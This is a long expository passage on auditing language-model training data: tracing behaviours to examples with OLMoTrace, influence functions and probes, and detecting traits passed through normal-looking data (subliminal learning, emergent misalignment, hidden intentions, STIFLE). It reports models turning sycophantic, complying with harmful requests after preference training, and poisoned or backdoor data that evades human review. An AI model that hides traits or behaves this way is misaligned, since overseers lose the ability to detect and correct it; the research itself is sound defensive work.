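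People did more of the work at the start in Feedback Forensics. The researchers wrote the list of traits, and the LLM judge and the formula measured them. This makes results easy to compare between datasets, but the tool does not measure unlisted traits unless the user also runs the automatic search. Sun and colleagues also began with a set of values, and their further analysis traced most of the changes to refusals.

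There is less evidence on how well other people would use these tools. Three outside researchers rated 47 of WIMHF's traits, and at least two of them considered each of 41 traits helpful for understanding what people prefer. But they were judging a finished list, which is easier than noticing a fault among hundreds of groups. The researchers who found the problems in Dolci had built the software and knew its statistics well. A first-time user of the explorer might scroll past a group labelled as fiction about ponds, because the label sounds harmless and the fault appears only in the pairs.

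## Tracing a behaviour back to the data

The audits described so far start from the data, but an auditor can also start from something the trained model did. For example, the model may have loaded an unknown software package in an answer about file formats, or agreed to a request that an earlier version refused. Estimating which training examples are responsible for such behaviour is called data attribution.

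Some attribution tools match the model's output against the training text. Others estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without a given example. A third kind compares the model's internal activity during the behaviour with its activity on each example. All of them produce a list of examples that may have caused the behaviour, which a person then reads. To find out whether those examples did cause it, somebody has to train the model again without them.

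### Matching the model's words

OLMoTrace, a public tool from Ai2, highlights the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It covers every stage of training, which for OLMo 2 32B Instruct means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half. Any stretch that lies inside a longer match is dropped.
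2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, so long matches and rare words give small products. It keeps the matches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
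5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and answer together as the query.

Trying every possible stretch would make the first step very slow, so the software does one lookup for each word of the answer. It searches a suffix array for the text from that word to the end of the answer. The whole text is almost never there, but the search finds where it would be in alphabetical order. One of the two entries next to that position shares the longest opening with the text, so a single lookup gives the longest match starting at that word. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

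The documents appear in a panel beside the answer. Clicking a highlighted phrase shows the documents that contain it, and selecting a document shows which phrases it shares with the answer. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents. An LLM judge rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, so many matches are only loosely related to the subject.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the model's answer. A model that writes "the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages that word it differently. The tool can also miss the real source if the model rewords it.

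This is a particular problem for code, because a model usually adapts the names of variables and functions to the user's program. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and checked whether OLMoTrace's method could find the originals. They also tested their own tool, which first searches by embedding and then compares short overlapping strings of characters. Each method's score is 100 if the original always comes first in the results and 50 if it always comes second.

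| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace improves with longer fragments, but much more slowly than the other tool. Every renamed variable interrupts a match, and longer fragments contain more renamed variables, so the search finds only short pieces that many programs share. The gap may be slightly exaggerated, because the other tool's scores seem to come from a test in which only half of the fragments had new names. The fragments were also altered copies of real code, not code that a model had written.

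Text search still works for a fixed name, such as that of the unknown software package, but it is little help for behaviour with no fixed wording, such as flattery.

### Estimating the effect of removing an example

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in Dolci Instruct SFT would take 2.15 million training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model instead.

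The calculation uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. If z is a training example, q is the answer under investigation and n is the number of training examples, then removing z changes the loss on q by about:

(1/n) × g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

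Here g(q) and g(z) are the two gradients, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing z upsets this balance and moves the minimum, with larger moves in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying g(z) by H⁻¹ gives the size and direction of the move, and multiplying by g(q) converts this into a change in the loss on q. If the result is positive, the answer becomes less likely without z, so z supported it.

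Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g(q) = (2, 1) and g(z) = (1, −1). The dot product of the gradients is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which suggests that z supported the answer. But if the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing each term by its curvature gives 2 × 1/4 + 1 × (−1)/0.5 = −1.5. So z worked against the answer, because it mostly affected the second parameter, whose low curvature lets it move easily.

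For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains the usual shortcut, K-FAC. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. A refined version, EK-FAC, is common in work on language models.

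The software still has to compute a gradient for every training example. In a timing test in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 fine-tuning examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the preparation of H. At that speed, scoring Dolci Instruct SFT would take about 29 days and C4 more than 13 years.

Influence functions can find training examples that share no wording with a model's answer. In one case from Barez and colleagues, a model translated a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text was about a singer's career, with each English sentence followed by a Chinese version.

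### How well influence functions work

Real training violates several of the formula's assumptions. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its lowest point, and H often has no usable inverse. The standard fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. With one fix, the formula predicts how the model would respond to a slight adjustment that keeps it close to its current state, which may differ from the result of retraining without the example.

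Estimating the effect of removing a single example may also miss the cause of a behaviour when many examples teach it. If 250 poisoned examples teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them will probably not change the model's behaviour. Each example could then have a low score even though the group is entirely responsible.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples have the property they are supposed to explain. They removed all sentences with a certain property from a corpus, such as those using "himself" or "herself", or those stating a particular fact. They trained one model on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus, and checked that only the first had learned the property. They then tested whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average,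 but many did not have the property. The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

Tracing a fact to its source documents is harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as what a made-up computer function returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, a fast gradient method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding documents that resembled the test question but didn't contain the answer reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. An ordinary BM25 word search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

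Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way the methods score a document. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model has learned well, because the gradient for a token predicted with probability p includes a factor of 1 − p. At 99 percent confidence, that factor is only 0.01. They removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, these changes raised the recall of the simplest gradient method from 1 percent to 100 percent.

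These gains are impressive, but they were measured on invented facts with a known source. For language models in general, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

### Comparing directions inside the model

Activation methods trace a behaviour to training data without using gradients. They take the difference between two sets of activations, the model's internal numbers for a text, and treat it as a direction. Software can then check whether the direction for a behaviour is similar to the direction for a training example.

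Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this to OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. The researchers noticed that preference training had made the model comply with some harmful requests if the user added an instruction about length or format. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused both before and after preference training. When the request included "(no more than 50 words)", the model still refused before preference training but complied in 95 of 100 attempts afterwards.

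To trace the behaviour, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that showed this exact pattern. For each one, they fed both responses, the refusal and the later compliance, to the model as it was before preference training. They subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliance and averaged the results into a single direction, b. For each preference pair, they took the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses, as Sun and colleagues did, giving a direction d. The pair's score is the cosine similarity:

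(b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative score means it pushes the model away. The researchers added b to the earlier model's activations to check that it represented the behaviour. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests that had a format instruction, but its compliance with those without one hardly changed.

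In four of the five highest-scoring pairs, the prompt is a request for crude or sexual stories and comic writing about real or fictional people. In the other, it is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. None of the pairs looks much like the message about a competitor. In all five, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses on 120 real user prompts by 63 percent. Switching the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 percent but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

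Twenty language models wrote the responses in this dataset, and removing every pair that involved any of four of them reduced the behaviour by 84 percent. However, the researchers tried four ways of choosing which models to remove, and each gave a different set, so 84 percent appears to be the best of four results.

Scoring all the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in computing time, not counting the cost of building the direction. A gradient method cost $320, and an LLM judge that rated how toxic each response was cost $500. The probe also gave the largest reduction when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when it removed 3,000, the smallest number tested. An auditor who plans to read the flagged pairs and delete only the worst might therefore do better with the judge.

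The study also includes a grid for auditors who don't yet know what behaviour to look for. Its rows are test prompts and its columns are training pairs. Each cell is coloured by how well the directions of its prompt and pair agree, and similar rows and columns are placed next to each other. In one block of prompts, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused. In another such block, the linked training pairs had the refusal as the chosen response, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach. Goodfire doesn't claim that the grid alone would have revealed the effect of format instructions.

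The same method failed on a different behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during preference training. They ranked the preference pairs by the direction of this behaviour and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000, but retraining did not reduce the rate.

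### Grouping influential data by theme

Ordinary influence functions explain one particular answer, so they can pick up irrelevant details. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model asked about revenge recommended buying a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The highest-scoring training data covered topics such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

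Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept's strength inside the model. The concept can be any direction in the activations, such as one that separates malicious responses from ordinary ones. With that direction, the method estimates how much each training example strengthens malice in the model, and the answer's wording affects the estimate less.

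To make the result readable, the team grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, such as "conspiracy theories", the software adds up the influence of the examples that activate it. A bar chart shows the features with the highest totals and how much of each total comes from deliberately bad data. For the revenge answer, the leading themes were slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, crime and the end of the world. An auditor can read this chart much faster than a list of thousands of examples, though the feature names can be wrong, as an earlier section explained.

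The team tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary and half bad, with faults such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had an LLM judge rate how malicious it was. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Removing whole themes instead of single examples also worked better with Concept Influence.

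The method's scoring took as long as ordinary influence functions, but the team showed mathematically that a much simpler calculation approximates it. The simpler version multiplies an example's activations by the concept direction, and it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, but it sometimes failed completely on mathematical solutions with deliberate mistakes, which look nothing like malice.

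The simple version did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on the 5 percent of the data that this version rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. This is a small improvement on a dataset that did little harm to begin with.

### When removing the top examples changes little

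In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Rosser and Lee report much less success with ordinary fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, about 1 percent of Dolci Think SFT. To save money, they trained only a small set of weights added to the model.

They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
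- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they scored all the examples with an LLM judge, a probe, an activation method and EK-FAC. They removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. The targeted removals rarely did better than the random ones, except for refusal. In one other case, removing the examples a probe scored highest seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had apparently failed to turn the model into an assistant.

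Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2 percent of the examples, or 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". For bold text, the researchers didn't need attribution because they could delete every bold marker in the data. After they did, the retrained model used bold in just as many answers.

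One possible reason is that the scoring methods don't work. Rosser and Lee tested this by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so they knew which examples the methods should find. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee then removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

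| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Bad examples caught | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge almost completely separated the two sources, and the misalignment disappeared. The methods can therefore work when the cause is a distinct group of examples. But this was an easy test for a judge, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise when read, and half of the data was bad.

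Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failure on the seven behaviours. One is that fine-tuning teaches them through weak signals spread over nearly all of the data, so removing any quarter of the examples would leave plenty of these signals. The other is that the model had already learned the behaviours in mid-training, as part of a typical AI assistant's character. Almost any fine-tuning that makes it act as an assistant would then bring them out together.

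Several further experiments favour the second explanation. The mid-training data includes fine-tuning examples from Tulu 3. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, all the behaviours except refusal became more common, although bold text and validating feelings increased less. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" was enough to make it behave more like the fine-tuned one. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 that had not gone through mid-training, targeted removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

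Neither explanation is established. Coding examples could carry weak signals of a general assistant style, as the first explanation requires. The behaviour of validating feelings is also still puzzling, because other tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught it, yet removing it from the main dataset did not work.

The small scale of the training is another reason for caution. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's published version. Some of the apparent changes in behaviour may just reflect how often the model responded as an assistant. The researchers also picked the seven behaviours by hand, so the results don't show what share of all behaviours would resist removal.

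The study is easier to reconcile with Goodfire's than it first appears, because both succeeded with refusal. Goodfire reduced a failure to refuse by 63 percent, and refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove. Refusals may be unusually easy to trace because relatively few examples contain them and they differ clearly from other responses. If so, success with refusals is weak evidence that the same tools can trace flattery or political bias.

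### Retraining as the test

An auditor can test an attribution by removing the suspected examples, retraining the model and measuring the behaviour again. She also needs to compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. In the mixture with financial advice, random removal reduced misaligned answers from 18.7 to 13.9 percent, so most of EK-FAC's apparent effect did not come from its ranking.

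Putting examples back is a useful further check. Rosser and Lee's model trained only on coding had not become more likely to refuse. When its training data also included the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, refusals returned. Together with the removal results, this is good evidence that those examples teach the model to refuse.

One retraining run may not be enough to show which data caused a behaviour, because training is partly random. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an early version of the experiment, removing the rewarded answers lowered the rate of this response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing other answers at random had no effect, so the rewarded answers were clearly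 the cause. But in the main experiment, the finished models gave the response 100, 40 and 70 percent of the time, although only the random seed differed. Comparing just two such models could easily suggest an effect where there was none.

The same study shows how an attribution score can look better than it is. Gradient methods picked out the responsible training steps four to five times as well as chance. Ranking the steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best of those methods in two of three runs. The methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model a lot. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual answers within the steps, the results varied from run to run, and even between two sets of answers from the same model.

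Reading the top examples cannot replace these tests. A dataset may contain thousands of harmful requests paired with compliant answers that make no difference to the model, yet a person who sees one such pair will readily believe that it taught the model to comply. Even the known bad examples in a planted mixture differ in how much they affect the model. EK-FAC caught more of the reckless financial advice than the activation method did, yet the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals gave twice as many misaligned answers.

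A successful test also applies only to the removed group as a whole. Goodfire showed that 30,000 pairs together caused much of the harmful compliance, but it did not show that the poem mocking a public figure contributed. An unsuccessful test is harder to interpret because the ranking may be wrong or the remaining data may produce the same behaviour.

Retraining is practical for small fine-tuning runs, although it was the largest expense in Rosser and Lee's project. Few auditors could afford to pretrain a large model again. They can train a smaller model on part of the corpus, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, but it may not show the behaviour. An auditor who cannot retrain may still have good reason to delete examples that break the dataset's rules, but she can't promise the developer that the behaviour will stop.

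## Data whose effect cannot be read from its text

Reading the examples an attribution tool selects helps only if something in their text is wrong. Some datasets change a model's preferences, and occasionally its values, even though a reader wouldn't object to any of the examples.

### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper later appeared in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiment uses two copies of one model. One copy, the "teacher", has a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait, then train the other copy, the "student", on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name the teacher's, while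 a control student trained on data from a teacher without the trait does not. The team also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per student. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. But the effect was inconsistent. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured dogs, elephants or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

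The team also charted how often each number occurred in the lists from a panda-loving teacher and in the control lists. The two charts were nearly identical, with peaks at numbers such as 123 and 678. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of list apart had an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random list of one kind higher than a random list of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

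Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud's team also failed to identify the trait with language models, whether they used LLM judges or put hundreds or thousands of the examples into the student model's prompt.

People have missed such traits as well. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, had human annotators and language models screen several datasets and remove every example they could connect to a target, such as Ronald Reagan. Training the model Qwen3-14B on what remained of the Reagan dataset still raised the share of answers naming him as a favourite from 9.4 to 98.4 percent.

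In preference data, the labels alone can carry the trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, where an unbiased model wrote every response and the biased model only judged them. They tested biases involving three animals with one 7-billion-parameter model, and the effect was weakest for pandas.

### How closely related the models must be

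Cloud's team found little or no transfer between models with different origins. They also proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output, whatever its subject, will move a student with the same starting weights towards that teacher. These results suggested the simple precaution of not training a model on the output of closely related models.

Later work weakens that advice. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows the share of students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

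| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore usually weak, but one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. The models were small, mostly with 160 million parameters. The largest gains between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its finished text, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

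Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. Most experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights, though only in a very small model.

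### A visible fault with a hidden effect

Emergent misalignment, which the previous section illustrated with reckless financial advice, is an intermediate case. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. A programmer who read the examples could see what was wrong with them, but would have had much less reason to expect the model to also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

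A visible fault in training data can be a poor guide to the data's effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8 to 45.4 percent. Fine-tuning on secure code instead raised the rate to 47.9 percent. Differences this small may be chance, but a reviewer who approved the secure code and rejected the insecure code would have gained nothing on this measure.

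In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of fine-tuning data can be predicted by reading it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. Leading language models then read 100 examples from a dataset and estimated the chance that each behaviour would increase. The estimates had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

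A more structured method reached 0.80. A language model searched the whole dataset and reported its corrupting patterns, and another rated how strongly these pushed towards each behaviour. A simple formula combined the ratings with how often each behaviour had emerged in other training runs and how often the model showed it before training. The most useful rating was the dataset's strongest push towards any bad behaviour, even when the forecast concerned a different one. On a test set where the behaviour increased in half the cases, the method was right 69.7 percent of the time. This accuracy could help an auditor decide which datasets to examine first, but it is too low for approving one. The team measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and removing the examples the method flagged in a real dataset did little to improve behaviour in open conversation.

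*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that attribution methods can help find the examples responsible for the misalignment once somebody has noticed it. This is easier than tracing subliminal learning because a reader can recognise bad advice when a tool flags it.

### Activations may show nothing

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a model's activations could reveal a bias behind normal-looking text, using lists from teachers that preferred various animals. They ran the original, unbiased model on 512 lists from each teacher and 512 control lists, and compared its average activations. They already had a direction representing each animal, so they knew what to look for. The differences in activations did not match these directions, and adding the differences to the model did not make it favour the animals.

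Gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, were more informative. They matched the right animals clearly in Gemma 2B and weakly in Llama 3.1 8B, but only when the teacher's preference came from a direction added to its activations rather than from written instructions. Hadley and Gultepe say they probably would not have identified any of the traits without the correct directions to compare against.

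Wang and colleagues had some success predicting the effect of training on a dataset. Before training the model, they averaged its activations over the dataset, added this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used the answers as the prediction. The method predicted that 25.8 percent of answers would name the panda, and the figure after training was 30 percent. For Reagan it predicted 22 percent, far below the actual 98.4 percent. For New York it predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83 percent, but the rate fell to 3.4 percent.

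These predictions are less impressive than they look, because the team tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. An auditor who does not know the outcome cannot choose the strength that way. Every example in the biased datasets also came from a biased source, while a real dataset would probably mix biased and unbiased sources. The two studies used different models and methods, so both results may be correct, but normal-looking activations are not enough to approve a dataset.

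### What a base model can detect

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had more success with a base model, one that has been through pretraining but not the later training that makes it an assistant. The auditor writes a description of an assistant, such as one that secretly wants to harm the user, and puts it above the user's question. The base model then calculates how probable the actual answer is as a continuation. The auditor repeats this with a neutral description and takes the difference:

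score = ln P(answer, given the harmful description) − ln P(answer, given the neutral description)

One answer gives only weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The table compares the resulting AUCs with those from asking a model directly which assistant had written the answers. Two models were asked, GPT-4.1 and the model that wrote the answers, and the table gives the AUCs of the better one.

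| Sources compared | Type of output | Base model | Better assistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Loves owls or has no special instructions | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Secretly harmful or has no special instructions | Text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secretly harmful or secretly friendly | Text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
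| Secretly harmful or secretly friendly | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The text answers gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a group member who has done little work. Filters had removed any answer that seemed harmful or unusual. Amram read many of the remaining answers and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them. The model that wrote them could not recognise its own either, with an AUC of 0.36. Qwen, a base model from another family, still reached an AUC of 0.82 on the secretly harmful answers.

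The method requires the auditor to guess the hidden trait in advance. Given six possible descriptions, the base model chose the right one 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. A vague description, "The assistant has a hidden intention", does not remove the need to guess. A longer version of it picked out the secretly harmful answers with an AUC of 0.95, but it also picked out answers from the owl-loving model, which had no hidden intention. The description seems mostly to detect that a model had special instructions.

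Even with an AUC of 0.94, an auditor would make many mistakes. If the scores of the two sources form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal batches will catch only about 45 percent of the harmful ones. The auditor must also know which 30 answers belong together. Amram's "secretly harmful" model was instructed to behave well, and separate tests found it no more harmful than usual, so the experiment detected an intention that had not led to any harm. The method has not yet been shown to work on intentions that a model acquired in training.

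### Putting the hidden trait into words

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) that would make the dataset most probable. It does not need a list of guesses. In theory, if a teacher got its trait from a system prompt, that prompt fits the teacher's data better than any other.

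SALVE adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt until it fits the data, because searching through all possible sentences would take too long. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, building the answer one sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that fit best.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that strongly preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. For one set of lists, its output described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A search in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts never identified the animal. For the same set of lists, it proposed a prompt describing a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

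The team then tested SALVE on real preference data, in groups of 25,000 pairs that looked unrelated to flattery or malice but taught models one or the other. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three attempts described the trait. Random groups of pairs almost always produced generic prompts, which is good evidence that SALVE does not simply invent traits.

An auditor can read SALVE's result in seconds but still has to judge it. One prompt correctly described flattery but also included being judgemental about carbohydrates. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had barely affected the student, so a positive result does not mean that training will do harm. The method works best when one instruction explains much of the data. In a large mixture, it could easily miss a weak trait and recover something more obvious, such as a preference for short answers. All the main tests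 used data that researchers had chosen or generated to carry a trait.

### Finding what several datasets share

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method for finding the trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. The auditor needs several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. She fine-tunes a fresh copy of one model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Each task should change the weights differently, while the teacher's trait should change them in nearly the same way every time.

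Averaging the changes is not enough, because the useful skills that the datasets teach can be much larger than the trait. STIFLE therefore also takes account of how much the changes vary:

estimated direction = S⁻¹ × average change in weights

Here S is a matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, and dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. (The division is this simple because the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated.)

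Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. A rule-based filter and GPT-4.1 had removed references to the teacher's favourite animal from the data. The team estimated the direction for the animal preference from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. At the right removal strength, the preference disappeared and the model still did its task well.

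An auditor can find out what the direction means by amplifying it and reading the model's answers. At moderately high strengths, the model mentioned the teacher's animal even in reply to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", but at higher strengths it wrote nonsense.

The mathematical guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The trait affects every dataset in the same direction, and more consistently than any skill does.
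- The tasks do not require the trait.
- The datasets are varied enough for their individual effects to cancel out.

A backdoor that appears only with a certain trigger might break the first assumption, and the team has not tested one. STIFLE also returns a direction even if the teacher has no trait. Egan and colleagues therefore call it a screening procedure. Their main results show how well it removes known animal preferences from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The team does not report a detection rate, which would require running STIFLE on many teachers with and without traits and counting how often an auditor reached the right conclusion.

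### What this rules out for visual inspection

The displays in earlier sections would not reliably reveal subliminal data. The text contains no suspicious phrase to search for, and a map that groups texts by meaning would not be expected to separate numbers generated by an owl-loving model from other numbers. A label check would find nothing to correct. Sparse autoencoders work from activations, so Hadley and Gultepe's result gives little reason to expect them to do better.

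Reading more examples does not help either. A reader who recognises none of the bad ones will estimate their prevalence at zero even after reading the whole dataset.

Charts that compare whole datasets might occasionally help. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and this kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in one family of small models. Those frequencies could differ visibly from those in control data. But in another family only 5 to 36 percent of the effect remained, and the panda charts show that a comparison can look normal. The auditor would also need control data from the same model without the trait.

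It is unclear how common such effects are outside experiments. Hu and colleagues point to early evidence, including Olmo 3's growing tendency to abandon correct answers (described in the previous section). Most of the other evidence comes from traits that researchers deliberately introduced.

### Testing the model and recording where data came from

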